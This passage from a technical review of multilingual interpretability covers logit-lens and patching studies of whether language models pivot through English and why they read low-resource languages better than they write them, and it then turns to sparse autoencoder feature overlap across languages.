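| Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B | Llama 2, then Chinese | mainly Chinese |
| Llama 3.1 8B | mostly English | English |
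| Aya-23 8B | 23 languages | English most strongly, with several others |

LLM-jp's intermediate language also depended on the output language. Japanese was more probable than English when the answer was in Chinese, but less probable when the answer was in French. Aya-23 likewise gave some probability to Japanese words while translating from English to Chinese. Chinese and Japanese share many characters, which may explain part of this pattern. Both teams tried to avoid overlapping words, but in Zhong and colleagues' example, the Chinese and Japanese words for "principle" begin with the same character.

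Whether English appears in the middle layers also depends on the model family. *Getting More from Less* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that answers in Mistral 7B could be decoded in English before they could be decoded in Chinese, Japanese or Russian. It found no English in the middle layers of Qwen1.5, which was trained on large amounts of both English and Chinese. The English pivot is therefore a common result of English-heavy training that not all multilingual models share.

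### Tests on low-resource languages

Most of these experiments used languages with plenty of text. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy in 20 languages, including Swahili and Bengali, but reported lens results only for Chinese, Japanese and Russian. Apart from a word-translation study that decodes 36 languages, the tests on low-resource languages appear to be small.

Wendler and colleagues ran all three of their tasks in Estonian, which they class as low-resource, on the smallest Llama 2. When the model translated into Estonian, the English word appeared before the Estonian one, as in the other languages, but the correct word's final probability was much lower than in those languages. In the cloze task, the model's success rate was slightly above zero in the middle layers, where the lens decoded English, but 0% after the last layer. The model may have understood a few of the descriptions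 but failed to produce the Estonian word. An effect this small is weak evidence, and Wendler and colleagues note that counting synonyms or having people write the descriptions might have raised the success rate.

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no sign of English when Qwen 2.5 3B processes Swahili prompts about social groups. The English words for the groups' descriptors had an average best rank worse than 40,000 among about 150,000 tokens. The predictions for Swahili and English prompts also grew further apart from the early to the late layers. The paper tentatively suggests that the model builds its English and Swahili representations of these concepts along separate pathways.

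The result does not establish this. Zhang and colleagues also found no English in the middle layers of an earlier Qwen series, so its absence may have more to do with the model than with Swahili. The lens also predicts the next word, so if the experiment decoded the hidden state at the descriptor itself, there was little reason to expect the English version of the descriptor. The growing difference between predictions does not rule out a shared concept either, because the difference would also grow if the model started from one concept and gradually turned it into English words in one case and Swahili words in the other.

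*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) includes results for Malayalam and Tamil, which have far less text on the web than the large European languages. When Gemma 2 9B translated French words into either language, English words appeared in the middle layers and persisted until the last few, where the Malayalam or Tamil words emerged. The English-first pattern thus extends to some languages with less data. But the model only had to write Malayalam or Tamil in this test, so the result doesn't show whether it maps words in those languages to the same concepts when it reads them.

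### Romanized words before the native script

The last layers sometimes contain pieces of the answer in Latin letters before it appears in its own script. Saji and colleagues call this latent romanization. As Llama 2 7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, they decoded pieces of the Hindi word *darwaza*, such as *aza*, between layers 20 and 29. The same sounds then appeared in Devanagari, the script of Hindi.

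To measure romanization, they counted how often a piece of the romanized word had a probability above 0.1 in the last ten layers. They found such pieces in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. Individual examples in Amharic, Arabic, Greek, Hebrew and Ukrainian looked similar. In Gemma 2 9B, romanized pieces appeared at most about 1% of the time per layer when the model produced the first token of a word, but the rate reached about 20% in most languages for the last token. Romanization is therefore visible only occasionally as an intermediate form.

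Some matches could be accidental, because a short piece such as *j* occurs in many romanized words. Counting matches with the romanized spelling of a different word would give a baseline.

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite Malayalam words in Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic or Greek letters, a task in which the sound of the word matters more. Romanized pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five scripts, and more often than in the earlier translation, repetition and cloze tests. They also traced the choice of script to a few components in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B. When they copied the activity of just five attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) from a Hindi text in Devanagari into a run on romanized Hindi, the output switched to Devanagari.

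For low-resource languages, a model may determine the right word before it determines the script. A lens test that counts only English and native-script words would miss the romanized form and could make the word seem to appear later than it does.

### Words without a token of their own

Each row of $U$ corresponds to one token, so the lens can display *water*, which is a single token, but only a piece of *maji*, which is split into more than one. The problem is worse for words split into more pieces. Somide found that the Llama 3.1 tokenizer needs twice as many tokens for Swahili text as for English, and almost ten times as many for Amharic. All the Chinese words that Wendler and colleagues tested were single tokens, but only one of the 99 Estonian words was.

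Researchers have two ways of scoring words that are split into several tokens, and each introduces a different bias. Wendler and colleagues add up the probabilities of all possible first tokens. For the Swahili word *maji*, these could include *m* and *ma*, which also begin many other words, so the Swahili score may be too high. Zhong and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens. If a model gives each of three tokens a probability of 0.5, the word scores 0.125, while a single-token English word with the same probability scores 0.5. English would look four times as strong even though the model was equally confident in every token.

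Gurgurov and colleagues point out that newer tokenizers, such as Llama 3's, split single Devanagari letters into bytes, and that this fragments the output of the lens. In UTF-8, the standard text encoding, each Amharic letter takes up three bytes, and all the basic letters start with the same one, so a correct prediction of that byte gives almost no information about the word.

Tokenization might also change what the model does. Wendler and colleagues noticed that the detour through English was shortest in the Chinese repetition task, and suggested that languages with their own word tokens depend on it less. Estonian does not fit this explanation well, because it has almost no single-token words but behaved much like Chinese in the repetition task and overtook English in the middle layers. The method used to score split words may have contributed to this result by raising the Estonian probability.

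The lens gives close to random output in the early layers, even for Chinese, so decoding those layers does not avoid the problem. The model also has to join the pieces of a split word in these layers. If it fails to do this correctly for a Swahili word, the lens may show only a missing or incorrect prediction later on. The same result could arise if the model processed the prompt correctly but had not learned the answer.

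### What a tuned lens adds

The output layer learned to handle final hidden states, and earlier ones may use a different format. A tuned lens tries to correct for this with an additional map for each layer:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(Ah + b)\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ until the predictions resemble those of the final layer. This can make early layers easier to decode, but it can also remove the evidence researchers are looking for. In the three-number example, a tuned lens could learn to use the 5 that encodes "answer in Swahili" and display *ma* where the plain lens displays *water*. Both Wendler and colleagues and Saji and colleagues avoided tuned lenses for this reason.

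In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied both lenses to the same hidden states, along with a third method that does not decode words. For each layer, this method describes the region that each language's hidden states occupy, then calculates which region a new hidden state most probably belongs to. The texts were exam questions in ten languages other than English, and the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

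The plain lens assigned much more probability to English than the other two methods, which mostly favoured the language of the question. The methods disagreed widely for Llama 3.1 and less for Apertus, the most multilingual model in the comparison. They measure different things, so their results can all be correct for the same hidden state. A state may lie in the Turkish region because of its language offset and still be closest to an English output vector. Bayazit and colleagues therefore caution against treating any of the methods as a direct measurement of the language a model works in.

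The comparison excludes very low-resource languages, where each method would be harder to apply. The region method needs enough text to describe each language. For open-ended text, both lenses rely on an automatic detector to identify the language of short decoded passages, and such detectors can confuse related languages. A tuned lens fitted mostly on English and other high-resource languages may also correct Swahili hidden states poorly. Differences between high- and low-resource languages could then come from the text used to fit the lens.

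### What patching adds

Unlike these methods, activation patching can show whether the decoded information affects the answer, because it copies a hidden state into another run and measures the change in output. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used it on sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the hidden state of the prompt's last token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time.

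As a control, they copied the state from a successful run on a different sentence. If both copies have the same effect, the state carries something general, such as the output language. If only the copy from the same sentence helps, the state carries that sentence's content.

At layer 16 of Gemma 3 4B, the two copies had the same effect. Both switched many outputs to English. On a 100-point scale of similarity to the English reference translation, each copy raised the score by about 28.5 points over the unpatched output, compared with about 8 points at layer 15. One layer later, the matching copy became better than the other. On multiple-choice reading questions, it raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while the state from an unrelated question stayed near the chance level of 25%. The order was the same in all three models:

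| Layer at which the effect begins | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Transfer of content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer interpret the first step as a default towards English, regardless of the sentence's meaning. However, in the runs behind this result, the successful prompt had asked for an English translation, so the copied state may simply have carried that request. The contrast with other output languages is better evidence that English is special, since most switches to those languages in Gemma began only at layers 22 to 24.

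The logit lens cannot separate a concept from a general tendency to produce English that is independent of content, so the English words it decodes from the middle layers could come from that tendency combined with a concept that is not itself English.

For low-resource input, the most relevant comparisons use prompts that ask for the same output language, such as Kashmiri to English and Hindi to English. At layer 17 of Gemma, the state from the same sentence in the better-understood language improved the poor translations by 1.8 points, while the state from a different sentence made them 2.4 points worse. The later layers could use content from the better-understood version, which suggests that the Kashmiri run lacked some of it. The improvement is small, but Qian and Scherrer replaced only one token's state, and the model could still use the other Kashmiri tokens.

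Saji and colleagues took Gemma 2 9B's hidden states for words in Hindi and other Indic languages and inserted them into a prompt that translates a different word from Malayalam into Italian. At suitable layers, the model produced the Italian word for the inserted concept, with almost the same probabilities whether the original word was in its native script or in Latin letters. The model can therefore represent simple words from these languages in a form it can use to write another language. The experiment averaged over several Indic languages in one condition and used Hindi alone in the other, so it cannot show whether the model does this less reliably for Gujarati or Malayalam words than for Hindi ones.

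## Understanding a low-resource language and writing it

A model may translate a Swahili sentence into good English and still write poor Swahili. *Omnilingual MT*, which presents Meta's translation models for more than 1,600 languages, says that existing models partly understand many languages they cannot reliably write, and calls this a "generation bottleneck". Weak alignment in the middle layers would not explain the difference by itself, so the problem with writing may lie in the last layers.

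### Translating in both directions

The simplest test is to have a model translate into and out of English. *Omnilingual MT* did this for 274 languages on the BOUQuET test set. It groups the languages by how many pairs of translated documents (mostly single sentences) exist for training: "high" (more than 50 million), "mid" (more than 1 million), "low" (more than 40,000) and "very low" (more than 1,000). The scores are chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation overlaps with a reference in letter sequences and words.

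| Languages | Gemma 3 27B, into English | Gemma 3 27B, out of English | Llama 3 8B, into English | Llama 3 8B, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 65.3 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 52.7 |
| Mid | 51.3 | 40.9 | 39.8 | 26.0 |
| Low | 34.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 | 13.1 |
| Very low | 27.4 | 14.8 | 21.6 | 9.5 |

The gap between Gemma's scores into and out of English grows from about 3 points in high-resource languages to nearly 13 in the very low group. Over the same range, its scores fall by 38 points into English and 48 points out of English. Most of the decline therefore affects both directions, and the extra difficulty of writing the language accounts for a smaller part. Llama's gap is already 8 points in high-resource languages and never exceeds 15, perhaps because scores near 10 cannot fall much further.

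This comparison is rough because, as *Omnilingual MT* points out, automatic metrics are not generally meant for comparing different target languages. A wrong word ending can lower the score more in one language than in another, and even an unrelated English sentence shares some letter sequences with the reference.

Human ratings show a similar difference. On a scale up to 5, the strongest competing system in Meta's comparison averaged 2.69 when translating from lower-resource into higher-resource languages and 1.61 in the opposite direction. However, it averaged 2.66 between two lower-resource languages, which is puzzling because this score should be about as low as 1.61 if writing a low-resource language were the main obstacle. The pairs in this last group may be easier, since each group contains different languages and this one has only eight translation directions.

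The asymmetry also appears in recent commercial systems. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five language models on pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages. Nearly all the systems did better into English, especially for low-resource languages. These are the chrF++ scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

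| Language | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.1 | 74.9 |
| Swahili | 60.6 | 68.1 |
| Nepali | 49.2 | 72.9 |
| Amharic | 31.5 | 60.7 |

Part of the gap for Amharic may come from its script. Most Ethiopic letters represent a consonant and a vowel together, so one wrong vowel changes the whole letter. Scores for translation into English may also be too high. The English sentences come largely from Wikipedia and the medical research database PubMed, and the test set has been public since 2020. A model that memorised the English originals would have an advantage only when translating into English. This is less of a concern with BOUQuET, which is newer and does not consist of existing English web text.

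Bansal and colleagues count a translation system as usable for a language if it passes a threshold on both BLEU and chrF++. Of the 20 or so languages that aid organisations had prioritised, about half had a usable system for translation into English, but only Lingala and Khmer had one for translation from English. Low-resource languages are generally harder to write than to read, but Lingala is an exception. Microsoft's system scored 65.6 translating into Lingala and 52.2 translating out of it.

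Some systems wrote in the wrong language. When Bansal and colleagues asked for Kurmanji, a variety of Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote only Sorani, another variety. *Omnilingual MT* reports the same tendency in every model tested on Bible verses in 1,560 languages. The competing models all produced translations of near-random quality outside their best 300 to 400 target languages, though better prompts might have helped them identify the rarer languages.

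Reading and writing also benefit from different kinds of help. For 20 difficult languages, the researchers behind *Omnilingual MT* tried further training on translated sentences, as well as retrieval, which adds similar sentences and their translations to the prompt. These are the chrF++ scores for their 8-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 24.1 | 29.9 |
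| Retrieval | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| Further training | 28.9 | 29.0 |

A few relevant examples may give a model the word meanings it needs to read a sentence, but writing one also requires grammar and vocabulary that the examples don't contain. Translation into English got slightly worse after further training, probably because the data repeated the same English texts many times.

Models still seem to read low-resource languages less well than English. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) compared five models' answers when the supporting evidence was in English with their answers when the same evidence was in one of 16 other languages. Switching from English lowered the overlap with the correct answer by 0.077 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. All five models did worse after the switch, and the loss was generally larger for languages with fewer resources.

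### The translation barrier hypothesis

In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the same asymmetry inside models. They propose that a model first solves a task in a form that depends little on the output language, then internally translates the answer into that language. They hypothesize that translation failures cause a large share of the poor output in low-resource languages.

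They tested it on word translation, where solving the task means little more than understanding the word. They chose 400 English words, split equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and collected translations and synonyms in 35 other languages from Google Translate. Two models, Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, then translated the words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 target languages (108 language pairs). The instruction was always in English.

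Bafna and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last ten layers to see which word each layer would predict. They counted a word as solved if any layer before the last gave a correct translation in any language except the source language. The final answer had to be correct in the target language.

From these counts, they calculated the translation loss proportion (TLP), the share of final failures that they attribute to the internal translation step. If $N$ is the number of words, $m$ the number solved at an earlier layer and $f$ the number correct at the end,

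$$\text{TLP} = \frac{m-f}{N-f}$$

Suppose a model solves 280 of the 400 words at a middle layer but gets only 100 right at the end. Of its 300 failures, 180 occurred after it had found the concept, so the TLP is 180/300, or 60%. The other 120 count as failures to solve the task.

The subtraction assumes that the 100 words with correct final answers are among the 280 solved earlier. This was true for about 92% of the correct final answers in each model, where a correct word in a language other than the target had already appeared at an earlier layer.

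Translation failures made up more than half of all failures in 65% of the language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. The proportion was highest from Spanish to Catalan for Aya (82.3%) and from Spanish to Marathi for Llama (91.1%). Even when the target language was Nepali, the middle layers often contained a correct answer, but few of those answers appeared in the final output. When the target was English, the models had little or nothing left to translate, and most failures occurred earlier.

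English was the most common language in the middle layers, but it accounted for only 30.7% of the correct intermediate answers in Aya and 48.5% in Llama. Most of the rest were in other high-resource languages. In Spanish-to-Uzbek translation, for example, the intermediate answer for "slow" was in Vietnamese and the one for "floor" was in Persian. The mix of languages depended little on the target language until about the last four layers.

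The source language mattered as well:

| Source language | Aya: solved at an earlier layer | Aya: TLP | Llama: TLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 76.1% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 25.3% | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Aya failed to understand most of the Telugu words, even when translating them into French. Llama did much better, with a final accuracy of 31.6% when translating from Telugu and 39.8% from Spanish, averaged over the target languages. The same low-resource language can therefore be much harder for one model to understand than for another.

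Aya's TLP for Telugu can be low even when its internal translation almost always fails. From Telugu to Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, Aya failed to solve 74% of the words, and almost none of the other 26% came out correctly in Cebuano, which gives a TLP of about 26%. The share of solved words that end up correct measures the translation step more directly. It would be close to zero here and 36% (100 out of 280) in the worked example.

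The two steps are also not fully independent. When Aya translated from Spanish, the share of words it solved at an earlier layer was 32.9 percentage points lower when the target was Amharic than when it was English. Asking for Amharic seems to make even the first step harder, so a model might still do worse in low-resource languages if its internal translation were perfect.

### How the scoring favours the middle layers

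The middle layers have many more chances to be right than the final answer. Each concept has about 200 accepted words across all languages except Spanish, found by adding up the average for each language, although some of these words coincide. The concept counts as solved if the prediction at any of nine layers matches any of them. The final answer is checked only once, and in Amharic it must match a single accepted word.

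If the correct answer is "cat", the middle layers may represent both "cat" and "dog" before the model outputs the Marathi word for "dog". Bafna and colleagues would record that the model found the correct concept but failed to translate it, even though the middle layers may never have favored "cat" over "dog". Counting how often the middle layers match the accepted words for another, randomly chosen concept would show how many matches occur by chance.

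The results for high-resource languages are another reason for caution. Except in pairs from Telugu or into English, translation failures made up more than half of Aya's failures in every language pair, even when the target was German or French. Aya writes both languages well, so these high proportions may partly reflect the generous scoring of the middle layers.

The lists of accepted words also put low-resource languages at a disadvantage. Google Translate supplied an average of 12.9 words per concept in Russian and 9.8 in German, but only 1.7 in Swahili, 1.1 in Nepali and 1 each in Telugu and Amharic, so a correct Amharic synonym would usually count as a translation failure. Catalan has only 1.4 accepted words per concept, which may help explain why Aya's highest TLP was from Spanish into Catalan, even though the languages are closely related. Bafna and colleagues had people check the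 Turkish and Polish lists, and the checks found few problems, but both languages have about ten words per concept. Chinese would be a useful comparison for Amharic because it also has just one accepted word per concept.

The decoding procedure may also miss some correct answers in the middle layers. For words with several tokens, Bafna and colleagues decoded each middle layer one token at a time, but always continued from the tokens that the final layer had chosen. This probably explains an odd result in Hindi-to-Turkish translation, where one layer gave the Korean word for "animal" followed by *lar*, a Turkish plural ending. A middle layer that started a word with several tokens in a third language might never complete it. This bias would lower the TLP, whereas the other two would raise it.

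The TLP is not the only evidence for a separate translation step. Llama's success at earlier layers varied less across target languages than its final accuracy did, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points compared with 21 to 29. The generous scoring applies to the middle layers for every target language, so it cannot easily explain this difference, but the uneven word lists could explain some of it. In a small test on four language pairs, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 solved about as many words at earlier layers as the smaller model and got more right at the end, but its TLP remained high.

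### Factual questions

Word translation may exaggerate the role of the last step because the concept is already in the prompt. A factual question also requires the model to recall the answer. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that even on factual questions, models failed mainly in the transition from shared concepts to the target language. Skipping some of the computation in the final layers improved both accuracy and consistency across languages.

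In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that most failures occurred earlier. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts, such as the main religion of Thailand, in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. In 78.3% of the errors, the correct English answer never became the top prediction in the middle layers. In the remaining 21.7%, it did, but the model still answered incorrectly.

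These figures do not directly contradict those of Bafna and colleagues. Lu and colleagues used a stricter test, counting only English intermediate answers rather than accepting a word in any of 35 languages. Their task also gave the model more chances to fail before the last step. At layer 16, the model's top prediction was the kind of fact in question, such as "religion", for 43.3% of the English prompts but only 32.7% of the others. The model was therefore already less likely to identify what the non-English prompts asked for.

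Even when the correct English answer appeared, the model gave the right answer in the language of the question only 39.6% of the time. Yet it correctly translated 56.1% of the answers when asked directly. To try to bring out this ability, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for factual questions from the average for translation prompts. They then added the difference to the last token's hidden state at layer 21 while the model answered factual questions. This raised the 39.6% success rate to 67.7%.

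Models therefore sometimes fail to write a known answer because they don't use an ability they have. This may explain fewer of the failures in low-resource languages, where the model may not have learned the word. Lu and colleagues didn't test any low-resource languages.

*PolyFact* (2026) describes similar failures in high-resource languages. In one example, the English word *London* ranked high in the later layers, but the model failed to produce the Spanish form *Londres*. Further training that encouraged consistent answers across languages moved the Spanish form ahead of the English one. Difficulty producing the answer in the target language is not specific to low-resource languages, though it may be more common there.

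### When a model settles on a language

To write a word in Khmer, a model needs to know the word and select Khmer as the language to write in. In their patching experiments, Qian and Scherrer found a general switch to English one layer before the transfer of content. They also tested where models select other languages.

They compared 22 pairs of translation directions. For one pair, they used 145 English sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well into Chinese but badly into Khmer. They measured how often a state copied from the Chinese prompt switched the output from Khmer to Chinese.

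Replacing the model's state at layer 16 with the average state from many successful runs switched the output to English at least as well as using the state from a single run. Adding the average difference between successful and failing runs, which leaves the rest of the original state in place, also worked at least as well. Adding the same direction for every sentence was therefore enough to make the model write English.

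Switches to other languages, most of which began only at layers 22 to 24, also succeeded less often:

| Language in the prompt | Language of the copied state | Share of outputs that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Khmer | Chinese | 44% |
| Khmer | Hindi | 42% |
| Nynorsk | Swedish | 12% |
| Ukrainian | Russian | 8% |

When the copied state came from a run that produced English, 68 to 94% of outputs switched. For the closely related languages at the bottom of the table, copying the state had almost no effect.

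The logit lens, which does not change the model's computation, identified similar layers. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic letters had a probability of at most 10% up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at the end. When it translated from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the probability of common English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3%. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the early default favours English and other high-resource languages in Latin script. Because the source text was English in both cases, some of the English words could also be traces of the input.

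The model may have a late signal for choosing between related languages even though the switching rate between them is low, because it could still use the prompt's five example translations to stay in the original target language.

Kashmiri, the clearest low-resource case in the study, did not follow the usual order. When the prompt asked for Kashmiri, copied states switched the output to other languages at layer 17, regardless of which sentence they came from. Gemma's Kashmiri was so poor (average quality 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1) that almost any other signal could override it. Even without patching, a language detector classified 91.8% of its supposed Kashmiri translations from one set of English sentences as Hindi. The detector may have confused the two languages because the texts share a script, but the result resembles the Kurdish case, in which models replaced the requested variety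 with a related one.

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) traced the choice of language to specific attention heads. They gave models five example translations and a new sentence, with no instruction. One altered version of the prompt removed the information about the target language by using example translations in a mixture of languages. Another removed the match in meaning by replacing the translations with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then restored the normal activity of one head at a time to see which heads made the correct continuation more likely again.

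Fewer than 1% of the attention heads had a large effect. The heads that carried information about the target language were mostly different from those that matched the meaning. Each group was similar across 20 translation directions between English and ten other languages, including Swahili and Wolof.

Turning off 1% of Gemma 3 12B's attention heads, chosen from those that carry the target language, ruined translation out of English, and the model mixed several languages within a sentence. When translating into English, it still wrote English, and quality declined more gradually. Turning off the heads that match meaning did the most damage in this direction. These results fit the idea that a model writes English by default and needs an additional signal to write another language, such as Swahili. Any weakness in that signal would hurt writing in that language more than reading it.

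Lasnier and colleagues also decoded the language signal into words, using the smaller Gemma 3 4B. For French, they found French words along with "French" and "Quebec". For Swahili, most of the top words were English, such as "Tanzania", "Kenya" and "African". The model may identify Swahili partly through its associations with East Africa, although few Swahili words are single tokens, so few could appear in such a list.

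The signal for matching meaning was largely interchangeable between translation directions, so Gemma 3 12B could translate in one direction using the signal from another with little loss of quality. The exception was Wolof, whose signals were less similar to those of other languages, by about 0.3 in cosine similarity, both into and out of English. This suggests that the model has difficulty understanding Wolof as well as writing it, because difficulty with writing alone should not affect the signals for translating from Wolof into English.

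## Features that low-resource languages share with English

A Wolof sentence can have a different hidden state from its English translation because the model failed to represent part of the meaning, or because it added something specific to Wolof. A single similarity score can't distinguish between these causes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help separate them by breaking a hidden state into a short list of features, ideally one per concept. Researchers can then check which features of the English sentence are missing from the Wolof one.

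### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on hidden states from a language model, which itself stays unchanged. The SAE learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the hidden state has numbers, and uses them to write each hidden state as

$$h = b + \sum_i f_i v_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant vector. Nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the reconstruction error, the part of the hidden state that the dictionary does not capture.

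The encoder computes the activations by scoring every feature on how well the hidden state matches a learned pattern, then setting most of the scores to zero. In the Gemma dictionaries that Qian and Scherrer used, a score is kept only if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature. Their Llama and Qwen dictionaries instead keep the $k$ highest scores. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, keeps 50 or 100 features out of 32,000 to 128,000. The decoder multiplies each nonzero activation by its feature's direction and adds up the results. Training keeps the reconstruction error small while allowing only a few active features.

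Suppose an SAE's dictionary has features for water, drinking and Swahili text. An English sentence about a child drinking water gives them scores of 3, 2 and 0, and its Swahili translation gives 1.5, 2 and 3. With a threshold of 1, the English sentence activates water and drinking, and the Swahili one activates all three features. If the SAE instead keeps only the two highest scores, the Swahili sentence activates drinking and Swahili text but not water. The hidden state still contains some information about water, but it is now part of the reconstruction error, so an analysis of features would miss it.

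Researchers can estimate how much a dictionary misses by running the model on reconstructed hidden states. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues did this for Llama 3 8B in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025). On their scale, 1 means the model predicts text as well as with the original hidden states, and 0 means it does as badly as with the hidden states set to zero. The reconstructions scored 0.93 for English and French, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese. The dictionary was trained mostly on English text, which may partly explain the difference.

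### Two measures of sharing

Feature overlap compares the features that are active on two texts, usually a sentence and its translation. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of active features,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In the water example, the overlap is 2/3 with the threshold and 1/3 when the SAE keeps two features, although the hidden states are the same.

Overlap scores can seem low even when two texts share most of their features, because the score divides the number of shared features by the number active in either text. Two texts that each activate 15 features and have 10 in common score 10/20, or 0.5. Features that mark a language lower the score further. If each text activates 32 features and four of those only identify its language, the score cannot exceed 28/36, or 0.78, even when every concept matches.

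The other common measure is how evenly a feature fires across languages, and it doesn't need translations. Let $p_\ell$ be language $\ell$'s share of all the times the feature is active, with equal amounts of text in each of $L$ languages. The evenness is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$E = -\frac{1}{\ln L} \sum_{\ell} p_\ell \ln p_\ell$$

A feature scores 0 if it fires in only one of five languages, 0.43 if it fires equally often in two and never in the others, and 1 if it fires equally often in all five.

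A feature can be equally active across languages without representing any concept. *LangFIR* (2026) describes one in Llama 3.1 8B that is active 88% of the time, regardless of the text, and another that responds to headings and punctuation. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model gave its answer to a problem. Many of them responded to the full stop or colon before the answer. Overlap scores also count such features, but comparing them with scores for unrelated sentences shows how much these features contribute.

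### Shared grammar in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features that languages share for grammatical concepts such as plural number, past tense and masculine gender. They used annotated sentences in the 23 languages that Aya-23 8B supports, and analysed layer 16 of both Aya-23 and Llama 3 8B. For each concept and language, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept in the hidden states. They then estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the classifier's decision, and kept the 32 most influential.

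For some concepts, the overlap between languages reached 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. By comparison, different grammatical concepts shared an average of 13.9% of their multilingual features, though singular number and masculine gender, which many words express together, shared 40.6%.

Brinkmann and colleagues removed the shared features from the hidden states to test whether the classifiers depended on them. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the classifiers' average performance in Llama to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. A small set of features therefore carried most of the grammatical information that the classifiers used in every language.

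A classifier may rely on information that the model does not use, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed one feature at a time while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Raising or lowering a single feature often changed a translation from present to past tense, or from singular to plural. Some interventions failed or produced nonsense, partly because they had to push the feature far beyond its normal range.

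None of the 23 languages is clearly low-resource. Hebrew and Indonesian, which Joshi and colleagues place in their class 3, are among the less well-resourced. The choice of concepts also makes shared features more likely. Almost every text contains plurals and past tenses, so a model could learn them from a modest amount of text, whereas a given noun may appear only a few times in a low-resource language's training data.

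Small models trained for the purpose give more direct evidence about scarcity. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. In one model, 90% of the text was English and each other language made up 2.5%. They analysed the models with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a sparse dictionary that reproduces what a model's layers compute and lets researchers trace features from one layer to the next. Features fired most evenly across languages in the middle layers and less evenly in the early and late layers. The pattern was the same when all five languages had equal shares, and in a model trained without English.

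A language can therefore join the shared space even with a small share of the training text. But Harrasse and colleagues gave all five languages equal weight when they built the tokenizer, an advantage that Amharic or Wolof rarely has. Even so, the tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the model recombined in its layers up to layer 3.

### Features that miss the same meaning in Serbian

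Serbian is a useful test case because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one script into the other without changing the words. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 FLORES+ sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both scripts, with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. The overlaps below are averages over all layers of Gemma 3 27B, using the hidden state at the end of each sentence.

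| Texts compared | Feature overlap |
|---|---|
| The same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian translations, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

The overlap between English and Russian is 0.39. Rewording a sentence in English also reduces the overlap, to 0.63, so much of the shortfall from 1 is not due to the change of language.

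Karne then examined individual features. An automatic system had labelled each one with a description such as "diseases and conditions". Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content, then measured how often they failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence:

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian translation | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
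|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

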